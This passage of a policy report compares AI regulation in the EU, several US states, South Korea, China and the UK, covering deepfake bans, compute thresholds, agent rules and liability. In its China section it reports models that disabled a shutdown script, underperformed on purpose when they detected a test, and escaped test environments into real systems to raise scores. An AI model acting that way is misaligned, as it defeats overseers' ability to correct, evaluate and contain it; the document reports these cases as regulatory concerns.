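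The second route places a duty on the makers of general image generators, even though the rule is formally a ban. Their safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get round them in foreseeable ways. A provider might remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse, filter requests and results, or act on reports of abuse. It must also correct misuse it discovers, although the regulation states that a provider of an open-weight model can do less after release.

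Suppose an advertising agency uses an image generator to dress a model in a client's jacket, and the program unexpectedly removes her clothes instead. The agency has not broken the ban, because it did not seek that result, but the generator's provider may have broken it. Someone at home who deliberately undresses a neighbour in a photograph is not a deployer, since the AI Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so that case is left to criminal law.

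Some US states are also acting against similar companies. Minnesota's ban on nudification technology took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that a judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI waited three months before suing. xAI has appealed, so its argument that the ban violates free speech remains unresolved. Virginia and Oregon have instead sued xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, under ordinary consumer-protection laws. They allege that it avoided industry-standard safeguards, and the company says it promptly tightened its protections. If the two states win, they will have enforced something close to the EU's safeguards rule without passing a law on AI.

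### Texas and the intent test

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (*H.B. No. 149*) took effect on 1 January 2026. It replaced HB 1709, a broader earlier bill. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes the act's obligations as fewer and much narrower than those in Colorado's 2024 act. The Texas act also creates a "sandbox", a programme in which companies can test AI with some protection from enforcement.

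For private companies, the main bans depend on intent. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The ban on systems for making child abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes is narrower, because it applies only when the developer's or distributor's sole intent is to produce or distribute such material.

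A company does not break the Texas law merely because its hiring tool puts one group at a disadvantage, because unequal results alone do not prove intent. The company is also not liable if somebody else uses its system for a banned purpose, and it has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing. This defence lets a developer look for faults without creating evidence against itself.

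Under an intent test, companies also know fairly clearly what they may not do, and they aren't punished for harm that nobody could have predicted. But they escape punishment for predictable harm too. A general image generator has many legitimate uses, so abuse is never its maker's sole intent. Texas's ban would therefore not cover a general image generator with no filters, whereas the EU's would. Intent is also hard to prove when hundreds of people worked on a product and none of them stated in writing that they wanted to harm anyone.

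### What the use-based rules cover

The differences become clearer when the same five cases are put to each law.

| Case | Colorado's 2026 law | Texas's HB 149 | The EU's Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app made only to undress people in photographs | Not covered | Banned | Banned |
| A general image generator with no safeguards against such images | Not covered | Not covered | Banned |
| A hiring tool that unintentionally disadvantages second-language applicants | Notice, explanation and human review | Not covered | Not banned, though high-risk duties apply from December 2027 |
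| A chatbot that helps an attacker to make a pathogen more infectious | Not covered | Banned only if someone built or deployed it to encourage such attacks | Not covered |
| An AI agent that causes a blackout by mistake | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Colorado's law does not cover the last two cases because it concerns decisions about individual people. A chatbot answering an attacker's questions is not deciding on a job or loan application, and an agent that opens circuit breakers may process no personal data. This gap follows from the legislature's aim, which was to address unfair decisions. The stricter 2024 act would have had the same gap.

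In Texas, the gap comes from the intent test. If a developer's safeguards fail and its chatbot answers the attacker, the developer did not intend to encourage an attack. The same is true if an agent finds a destructive way to carry out a harmless instruction.

A legislature could more easily extend the EU's new safeguards rule to such cases, by banning the sale of any model that foreseeably gives expert help with chemical weapons and lacks adequate safeguards. This would be close to a provision New York removed from the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models.

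A similar ban for weapons would be harder to enforce than the ban on intimate images. An inspector can see within seconds whether a program has undressed someone, and can repeat the test thousands of times. Checking whether a model's instructions for a nerve agent would work takes scarce expertise and possibly a dangerous experiment. The standard may also be too lenient for weapons, because safeguards that make abuse "sufficiently" unlikely will still allow some abuse.

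### Whether criminal and biosecurity laws fill the gap

Supporters of use-based rules can reply that an AI law does not need to mention weapons because other laws already do. Under US federal law, anyone who develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. It is also a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent federal crime. Laboratories must register with the government before they handle the most dangerous pathogens. These laws apply whether a person got instructions from a chatbot or a library.

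This reply is strong when someone deliberately misuses AI and the authorities have a chance to intervene. Police can arrest a person for developing a weapon without waiting for an attack, and controls on laboratories can stop someone who has good instructions but no pathogen. The threat of prison is much less useful against an attacker who expects to die or lives abroad. That threat also does not grow as AI becomes more capable. If AI raised the number of people with the desire and skill to make a weapon from 100 to 1,000, the police would have ten times as many potential attackers to find.

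The developer is harder to reach under criminal law. The offence of teaching someone to make a weapon requires intent or knowledge about the crime, and a developer whose model answers an anonymous stranger normally has neither. Florida prosecutors are nonetheless investigating OpenAI, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial Colorado Litigation and Other AI Developments*, over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the suspect in a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, including guidance on weapons, timing and the location of the target. They have demanded OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users' threats of harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT gave only factual responses.

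The prosecutors began their work after people had died, whereas California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their precautions against catastrophic risks in advance.

The reply is weakest for accidents. Offences based on recklessness or negligence exist, but a prosecutor has to show that someone fell well short of reasonable care, which is difficult when the technology is new and nobody has agreed what reasonable care involves. Safety rules for particular industries help in some cases, since an electricity company has to keep its network reliable whatever software it installs. They do not help when an agent escapes from its developer's test environment, because it has not yet reached any regulated business. Colorado's duties would not apply to the developer either. Nor would Texas's bans, since the developer did not intend the agent to escape.

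## South Korea: a computing threshold and a list of sectors in one law

South Korea regulates both models and uses in one statute, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The act places safety duties on companies with "high-performance" AI, a category that depends partly on training compute, and separate duties on companies with "high-impact" AI in listed sectors such as energy and lending. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content. The Ministry of Science and ICT oversees all three sets of duties.

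| Part of the act | What triggers the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance AI | At least 10^26 training operations, plus two further conditions | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry |
| High-impact AI | Use in a listed sector, with a possible serious effect on life, safety or basic rights | Manage risks, protect users, explain results, provide human oversight, keep records |
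| Generative AI | Offering users a product or service that generates content | Tell users about the AI and label its output |

The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that a system has to meet both sets of requirements if it is both high-performance and high-impact.

### Three conditions for high-performance AI

The government set the exact test in an enforcement decree. According to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a system must meet all three of these conditions:

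- Its training used at least 10^26 operations in total.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

Under Article 32 of the act, the company must then identify, assess and reduce risks while it develops and operates the system. It must also set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results of both to the minister.

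Korea's compute threshold is the same as California's and ten times the EU's. In California, exceeding it is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but in Korea, a company that used 3 × 10^26 operations could still argue that its model is unlikely to have a broad and serious effect. More worryingly, a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations is outside Article 32 however dangerous it turns out to be, because it fails one of the three conditions. The European Commission can designate such a model, but the Korean ministry cannot.

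IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that the high computing threshold means very few models will ever qualify. "Ever" is probably too strong, since developers keep using more compute. A bill that the opposition politician Kim Sung-won introduced in August 2026 would address the problem differently, by letting the state designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

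According to the law firm Baker Botts, a draft notice would give a company three months to report to the ministry after confirmation that its system is covered. The company would then have to report again within a month of a major change or newly discovered risk, within seven days of a serious incident, and otherwise once a year. The notice was still a draft on 24 August 2026, when the software industry group BSA (2026) asked the ministry to postpone it until the government had finished revising the act.

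### Whether any model meets the conditions

Two days before the act took effect, officials told reporters that no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald. ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다* (2026) quotes a social media post from that week in which vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that 10^26 operations corresponded to a superintelligence that even the leading AI companies had not yet built.

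Ryu was probably wrong about the compute. Epoch AI, a research institute, had already estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. The officials' broader statement is harder to disprove, because a model that meets the compute threshold must also meet the other two conditions, and both leave room for judgment.

In September 2025, The Asia Business Daily reported that the government expected models to reach the threshold soon. After another year of larger training runs, it is hard to believe that every model is still below it. But the government does not appear to have announced a change of position, and 김's mid-November 2026 account of the three conditions names no model that meets them. If the January statement still holds, the reason must be how the ministry interprets the other two conditions.

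### The claim to be first

South Korea's safety duties for frontier AI were not the first to take effect, though Korean officials described them as a world first. The EU's duties for models with systemic risk began to apply on 2 August 2025, almost six months before Korea's, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks before the Korean act. The Korean parliament passed its law in December 2024, before California passed SB 53, but the EU's AI Act had entered into force that August.

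Korea was the first country to adopt such duties in a national law of its own, since neither the EU nor California is a country. But that is a much smaller claim, because the EU's rules already applied in 27 countries. Korea was also not the first to back the duties with penalties, because it suspended its own fines until after the EU's had begun.

Critics used a broader version of the claim against the government, saying that Korea was the first country to enforce AI regulation. In the same post, Ryu wrote that this was untrue because the EU, China and California were already doing so.

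Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, argues that a country that regulates first cannot learn from others' mistakes. His example is a 2009 Korean rule that made internet users register under their real names. Hackers stole millions of the names, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012. The warning applies better to the act's sector rules, which took effect before the EU's, than to its frontier duties. For those duties, Korea could draw on the EU's Code of Practice, which the EU had issued before the Korean ministry published its draft decree in September 2025.

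### High-impact AI in ten sectors

The act defines high-impact AI as systems that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that someone uses in a listed area. As translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list covers:

- energy supply
- drinking water
- healthcare services
- medical devices
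- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- assessments that significantly affect someone's rights and obligations, such as those for jobs and loans
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of pupils in schools and early education.

The government can add further areas by decree, but IAPP reports that the ministry chose not to.

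A disaster could happen in several of these sectors. In Korea, an agent that operated circuit breakers without human approval would seem to count as high-impact AI already. But the EU's duties for such systems have not yet begun, and California's SB 53 imposes none.

The company responsible must have a plan for managing risks and measures to protect users, assign people to oversee the system, and keep records of its safety measures. It must also explain, as far as is technically feasible, what the system decided, the main criteria it used and what data its developer trained it on. Cooley (2026) notes that companies need only "make efforts" to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Companies still have some commercial reason to do the assessment, because government bodies must give priority to products that have had one.

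The ministry reads the definition narrowly. *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) reports that the ministry does not consider a system high-impact if a person keeps meaningful control of the final decision. A program that scores loan applicants for a bank clerk would therefore generally not count. At the January briefing, officials said no domestic service was yet high-impact and gave fully self-driving cars as a possible future example.

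The act's definition of high-impact AI does not mention full automation. The ministry's reading is also hard to reconcile with the duty of human oversight. If a lender's system rejects people automatically, the lender must appoint someone to oversee it. But if a clerk has the final say, the system may no longer be high-impact, and the lender would then escape that duty and the others, even though a clerk who approves 400 recommendations a day may have little control over any of them.

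Companies must decide for themselves whether their systems are high-impact, but can ask the ministry if they are unsure. They had made only about ten such requests by September 2026, according to Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다”* (2026). The ministry is revising its guidelines and hopes to finish in January 2027.

### The lender that provides loans and not AI

Suppose a lender in Seoul trains its own model on past repayments and lets it approve or refuse loans with no human involved. Loan assessment is on the list and no human decides, so this looks like high-impact AI even on the ministry's reading. But the duties apply only to an "AI business operator", which under the act either develops and provides AI or uses AI provided by a developer to offer its own product or service.

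The lender can argue that it fits neither description. It developed the model but keeps it inside the company, and it provides customers with loans instead. Nor did it get the model from an outside developer, as the other description requires.

*어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reported that Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, raised this problem at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026. On this reading, the lender might not even have to tell applicants that it uses AI, and people who don't know that AI was used to refuse them can hardly challenge the result. Kang wanted the government to define the two kinds of operator clearly enough to rule out the argument that in-house AI is exempt.

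A court might well reject the argument, because the act lists loan assessments by name and "provide" could include offering a loan service that runs on AI. The EU avoids the question by placing duties on deployers as well.

If the lender had bought the model from a software firm, that firm would at least have a developer's duties. Building it in-house could leave nobody with any duties, even though a single company would have the knowledge and control that were divided among three companies in the hiring example.

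An electricity company that wrote its own agent to control its network could make the same argument, because it provides electricity rather than AI. So could an investment firm that trained a very large model only to trade. A company such as OpenAI could not plausibly deny that it provides AI, but it might dispute whether its duties cover a model it uses only internally.

### Dividing responsibility between developer and operator

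Even when the act clearly covers two companies, it can be unclear which must do what. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the same seminar that the act does not adequately address how developers and operators should share responsibility or how victims get compensation.

Jeong was particularly concerned about AI agents. An agent may take many steps in a few seconds, which makes it difficult to find the one that went wrong. A model may also work properly when the developer supplies it but become defective after further training or an update. He wanted the law to distinguish the roles of the companies involved and require records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. He also wanted it to specify which actions need a person's approval beforehand, since checking afterwards may be too late and checking every step would defeat the purpose of using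 an agent. But he urged legislators to study the costs and effects of any new rule before adopting it.

CCIA (2025), which represents technology companies, made a similar complaint before the act took effect. It objected that the law used "AI business operator" too broadly, and asked for separate duties for those who build systems and those who put them into services. Technology companies may hope that a clearer division will reduce their own duties, but Jeong also supports one, which suggests that the problem is real.

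The labelling rules are more definite. The duty falls on the business that ultimately provides the service to users, according to SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥"*. Realistic fakes need a label that people can easily notice, and a fake video exported from the service must carry a watermark throughout. Private users have no labelling duty, nor do broadcasters or publishers that only use AI tools. If someone made the fake video of a central banker with a Korean service, the provider would have to mark it, but the act would not require a social network to check for the mark as the video spread.

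Two of the bills before parliament would assign duties more precisely. One would require developers to add machine-readable labels and service companies to add labels that people can see. The other would require businesses to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems.

OhmyNews' *배경훈 부총리 "AI 자율화 시대가 국가 경쟁력 좌우"* reports that on 25 November the law professor Yoon Hye-sun proposed a different solution, in which AI providers would take out liability insurance to pay for accidents. This would help victims without making them wait for a court to identify the faulty step, but the law would still have to define "provider", the term that is hard to apply in the lender's case.

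### A grace period, corrective orders and small fines

The government promised a grace period of at least a year. It runs until 22 January 2027, and officials may extend it. During this time the ministry does not normally investigate or fine companies. It makes exceptions for cases such as fatal accidents and serious violations of human rights, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선"* (2026). A support desk gives companies confidential advice in the meantime.

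After the grace period, the ministry can demand documents and inspect premises when it receives a complaint or suspects a violation. It will normally begin with a corrective order. The Korea Herald reports that the ministry will fine companies only if they ignore the order, up to a maximum of 30 million won (about $20,300). According to IAPP, companies can also be penalized for failing to tell users about AI or failing to appoint a representative in Korea.

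Officials can contact the representative when a developer is abroad. A foreign company without a Korean office must appoint one if it has global revenue of 1 trillion won, Korean revenue of 10 billion won or an average of more than a million daily users in the country. The maximum fine would be 0.003% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of 1 trillion won.

A developer that never assessed the risks of a high-performance model could therefore wait for an order, comply with it and pay no fine. The order matters more than the fine because it can require a company to stop what it is doing. But the ministry must first discover the violation, and officials have said that even after the grace period they will reserve investigations for exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths.

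## China: duties on service providers and platforms

China regulates AI mainly as a kind of internet service. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which supervises online content, has issued a series of regulations, often jointly with other ministries. Nearly all of them bind companies that offer a service to the public. China has no general AI law and no compute threshold.

The reason is largely historical. A regulation from 2000 made Chinese websites responsible for keeping banned content off their pages, and officials later extended this approach to apps, social networks and AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China's 2025 draft rules for human-like chatbots (*国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*) still list that regulation among their legal bases. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, by the lawyers 贾 and 龙 (2026), explains that the regulator has to rely on other laws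 for its authority because China has no AI statute.

Because of this origin, the heaviest duties fall on services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", roughly those that people could use to spread views or organise. This normally includes a public chatbot but not a program that designs proteins for a single laboratory, even though the program could be far more dangerous.

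### Five sets of rules since 2022

| Subject | In force since | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Services that select, rank or push content | File the algorithm, let users switch off personalisation, avoid unfair personalised prices |
| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Services that generate text, images or voices, and their technical suppliers | File the algorithm, verify users' identities, label content |
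| Generative AI | August 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public | Use lawful training data, keep out banned content, handle complaints |
| Labels on AI-made content | September 2025 | AI services, app stores, social networks and people who post | Add labels or check for them |
| Human-like interaction | July 2026 | Services that offer continuing emotional interaction, and app stores | Assess safety, protect children, discourage dependence |

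*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes the system as basically complete with the fifth set of rules. Each set adds to the earlier ones, so a companion chatbot may have to comply with all five.

Two of the sets of rules also cover companies further up the supply chain. The synthetic-media rules require technical suppliers to file, and the law firm Han Kun (2023) takes these suppliers to include companies that provide the underlying model. The generative AI rules count anyone who offers the technology through a programming interface as a provider. A developer that sells access to its model this way can therefore have duties even if another company makes the app. These duties apply because the developer supplies a service, so training the model alone would not trigger them.

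The CAC moved quickly on its newest rules, publishing a draft on 27 December 2025 and issuing the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the final version applies only if the emotional interaction is ongoing, and it exempts customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research.

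The draft's penalties, as Mondaq describes them, were limited to warnings, orders to correct problems and suspensions, plus any fines under other laws. The final rules add their own fines of up to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm.

### One chatbot, from filing to social network

In China, a start-up that has trained a model and wants to release it as a free chatbot must first carry out a security assessment. A 2024 technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, specifies the tests. The company must write at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. Staff then check a sample of the chatbot's answers, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions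 it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. The 5% limit prevents the company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

The start-up sends its results to the CAC's provincial office, which examines them before the national office decides. This step is officially called "filing", but it works much like a licence because the company has to wait for clearance before it launches. A separate filing describes the algorithm and is closer to ordinary paperwork.

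If the start-up later adds a virtual girlfriend, it must do another safety assessment before launching the feature. It must assess the service again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These assessments cover matters including users' ages, how long they spend on the service and how the company responds to emergencies. Children may not use the virtual girlfriend. If an adult user talks about suicide, the company must intervene and promptly notify the user's emergency contact.

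The app store must check that the start-up has completed its assessment and filing. If the store finds a violation, it must act, for example by refusing to list the app, suspending it or removing it. Under the labelling rules, the store also asks whether an app generates content and checks the app's labelling arrangements.

If a user makes a fake video of a central banker with the chatbot, the start-up must put a visible label on the video and a hidden one in the file's metadata. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, identifies GB 45438-2025 as the mandatory standard for these labels. When the user posts the video, the social network must check for the hidden label and, if it finds one, tell viewers that AI made the video. If the label is missing but the user says they used AI, the network marks the video as possibly AI-made. If the user does not say so but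 the network detects traces of AI, it marks the video as suspected of being AI-made.

Unlike South Korea's act, these rules use information available to the social network, though a label alone may not stop worried customers from withdrawing their money.

### Models used internally and research

The 2023 rules exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Latham & Watkins expect that the human-like interaction rules also exclude research, development and internal use. The start-up could therefore train a much more capable model and use it for a year to write software or trade shares without filing it under either set of rules.

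The bank in the hiring example would also be outside the generative AI rules if only its recruiters used the tool. China's data-protection law still gives its applicants some protection. It requires automated decisions to be fair and lets people ask for an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them.

China does regulate some AI research. Han Kun (2026) reports that ten government departments published rules on AI ethics reviews in April 2026. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, and certain high-risk projects affecting human behaviour, emotions or health also need an expert review. These rules are an important exception because they can apply before a product exists, but a committee that the developer appoints is a weaker check than an outside regulator.

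Operators of critical infrastructure have duties under the Cybersecurity Law even if they offer no AI services. Since January 2026, security failures with especially serious consequences, such as the loss of a critical system's main functions, have carried fines of up to 10 million yuan. An electricity company that let an insecure AI agent control its network could face a much larger fine than the maker of a harmful companion chatbot, but the law does not specify how the company should supervise the agent.

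### The 2026 policy on AI agents

Zhao writes in *China's new AI rules* that China's earlier AI regulations gave little guidance on autonomous agents. In May 2026, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on such agents. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the policy treats "operational loss of control" as a security risk and calls on developers to become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Under the policy, users should know what an agent decides on its own and should keep the final say.

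Chinese policy documents of this type normally direct officials and guide companies but carry no penalties of their own. This one therefore probably binds developers only if regulators turn it into rules or standards, although Reuters describes some of its points as requirements.

### AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

TC260 released the third version of its safety framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write it under the CAC's guidance. The first version, in 2024, raised the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is more concrete, citing reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems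 to improve their scores. It also warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the framework covers both. It lists foreign export controls on chips and software as a supply-chain risk, alongside faulty components and stolen models. OhmyNews points out that the framework also covers threats to state ideology and the loss of cultural diversity, which American proposals on extreme risk leave out.

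The framework sets separate responsibilities for developers, service providers and users, and gives separate guidance on research, deployment, operation and use. According to OhmyNews, each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person approves its high-risk actions, and the operator cancels the agent's credentials when retiring it.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), explained that the framework is voluntary guidance, not mandatory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company. A developer that ignores the advice on research breaks no rule, but its next filing may be more difficult.

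### The mandatory standard for agents

China is drafting a national security standard for AI agents that would have legal force. 宜 (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, reported in July that the national standards authority had approved work on the standard, "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications". The state-owned operator China Mobile is leading the drafting with a standards institute and the national cybersecurity emergency centre. The drafters are supposed to turn broad safety principles into requirements that inspectors can test.

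The standard is not yet binding. Once it takes effect, companies will have to meet it before they can lawfully provide the products and services it covers. It focuses on agents offered to the public, so it would probably not cover an unreleased agent in its developer's laboratory or one that an electricity company built for its own control room.

China also published seven standards in June 2026 on how agents identify themselves, communicate and use tools. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026), the market regulator plans to make the part on identity codes mandatory at a suitable time. These codes could help investigators find out whose agent caused an accident, if the agent was still using its own.

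### Plans for AI legislation

A national law could also apply to research and internal use. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for better AI legislation and work on rules dividing rights and responsibilities among developers, operators and users. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. This commits the government to a direction but places no duty on companies. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on whether China needs a dedicated AI law.

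### The Supreme People's Court on civil liability

On 7 September 2026, China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued 24 articles of guidance to lower courts on AI disputes. The court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) presents them as a way to make full use of existing law until China has a dedicated AI law. The guidance creates no new form of liability, but companies can expect judges to follow it.

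A victim normally has to prove fault. The Supreme People's Court tells judges to consider how autonomous the system was, what precautions its developer and provider took, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm (full text in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》*). Judges should also distinguish general models from specialised ones, and open models from closed ones. This is close to Reed and colleagues' view that responsibility should depend on knowledge and control.

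Product liability, which does not require proof of fault, applies only to AI in physical form. A warehouse owner can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness if a defective robot starts a fire, but has to show that somebody was at fault if a software agent deletes the warehouse's records. Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI* lists the factors for deciding whether a physical product is defective, including its ability to learn, its updates and the user's degree of control.

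The court adapted the notice-and-takedown rule for websites to cover generated content that damages someone's reputation or privacy. Once a victim sends the provider initial evidence and proof of identity, the provider must take measures such as stopping the content and blocking the prompts that produce it, or it becomes liable for the damage. This process suits a person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal, but it does little for the potential victims of a pathogen, who cannot know that a chatbot is helping someone make it.

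People's Court Daily's *技术不是"免责牌"，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that members of the court's judicial committee wanted, in a discussion, to curb companies' pursuit of profit and make them take more responsibility for safety. The fault rule is fairly lenient by comparison, and the guidance also allows some exemptions for open-source developers.

### Sanctions and court cases

Chinese authorities have mostly enforced AI rules through warnings, suspensions and removals. In 2024, officials in Chongqing warned the company behind an AI writing website that had generated banned information, and suspended the site's writing function for 15 days. In June 2025, the CAC said the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports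 that enforcement intensified in 2026, partly because of the labelling rules.

Criminal law allows much heavier penalties. In September 2025, a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind Alien Chat, a companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit, one for four years and the other for 18 months. They had written instructions that led the underlying model to produce sexual conversations. Both appealed.

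Damages in civil cases have been modest. Mondaq's *AI"犯错"，谁之过？* compares three cases with quite different results:

- In a case filed in 2025, a man sued after a chatbot gave him wrong information about a university, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue. He claimed 9,999 yuan and lost, because the company had given clear warnings and taken reasonable steps to make its answers reliable.
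- A platform that let users train image models on pictures of the superhero Ultraman had to pay 30,000 yuan for contributing to copyright infringement.
- The maker of a writing tool that produced fake personal recommendations for the social network Xiaohongshu had to pay 200,000 yuan for unfair competition.

The courts expected more of companies that designed a service for a particular purpose and profited from the results than of providers of general chatbots, who could not easily predict the output. This approach is reasonable for bad advice about universities, but for extreme risks it would give the most leeway to the providers of some of the most capable systems.

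On 16 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court added a model case about an AI search engine that displayed a link to a pirated television drama. According to Mondaq, the company was not liable because it removed the link the day the copyright owner complained.

All of these cases concern content or commercial harm. None of them tested whether a developer had looked for dangerous capabilities in its model.

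### Control at the point of service

The case for China's approach is that officials decide whether to allow a product before the public can use it. In 2023, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, and several major products appeared soon after the rules took effect in August. Foreign companies also have to wait. Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024, but Southern Metropolis Daily reported its clearance in China only in July 2026. The filing was probably not the only cause of the delay. By contrast, California does not require official approval before a model's release.

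Control over distribution also makes orders easier to enforce. A fine of 200,000 yuan is small for a large technology company, but removal from every Chinese app store could end its business. The regulator can also change the tests without a new law, so it could fairly quickly add a test for help with biological weapons.

Some content controls already help prevent people from using AI to make weapons. Public chatbots must refuse many requests related to terrorism or crime, and identity checks make it harder to ask anonymously, which may deter attackers. But this deterrent depends on close monitoring of what people write, and the same checks discourage political criticism.

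The pass marks are also poorly suited to preventing help with weapons. A 5% failure rate may be tolerable for insults, but someone who wants a nerve agent needs only one useful answer. They could also avoid the provider's filters by running an open-weight model on their own computer.

These rules fit loss of control less well, because it can happen before there is any service to license. A company might be testing an agent that it plans to file in six months or never intends to sell. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. But the CAC's main power over a chatbot is to keep it from the public, which would not stop an agent that has already escaped from a laboratory.

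Some Chinese researchers want to divide duties more precisely. For human-like services, 董 and 汪 (2026) propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers, and a risk assessment beforehand. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), from a World Internet Conference project to which Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed, makes a broader proposal. It argues that responsibility should reflect each organisation's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. Where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, limits set in advance, and a way to shut the system down.

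China could add those tests to its existing filing system for public services. It would have to make the duty begin during development to cover an agent that only the company itself will use.

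## The United Kingdom and the US federal government: existing regulators and voluntary testing

Neither the UK nor the US federal government has a law that places safety duties specifically on frontier developers. Both leave most uses of AI to existing regulators and test the most capable models by agreement with their developers. In June 2026, however, US officials used export controls, a much older power, to make a developer withdraw two models within hours.

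### The UK's principles and existing regulators

The British approach dates from *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, a white paper that a Conservative government published in March 2023. It set out five principles:

- AI systems should be safe, secure and robust.
- Organisations should be open about how they use AI and able to explain its decisions, to a degree that suits the risk.
- AI should not discriminate unlawfully or treat people unfairly.
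- Somebody should be accountable for a system throughout its life.
- People should be able to contest a harmful decision and get redress.

These principles are not law. Ministers asked existing regulators, such as those for data protection and finance, to apply them under their existing powers, and did not create an AI regulator. The white paper anticipated a later legal duty on regulators to take the principles into account, but Parliament has not passed one. The government also thought it was too early to decide how to divide legal responsibility along the AI supply chain.

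Older laws often cover everyday harms. If the bank's hiring tool marked down people who write in a second language, a rejected applicant could sue the bank for indirect race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. She would not have to prove intent, though the bank could try to justify its method. The government has also banned some uses. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech Narayan (2026) gave as AI minister, mentions his ban on using AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent.

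### Medical devices and the model underneath

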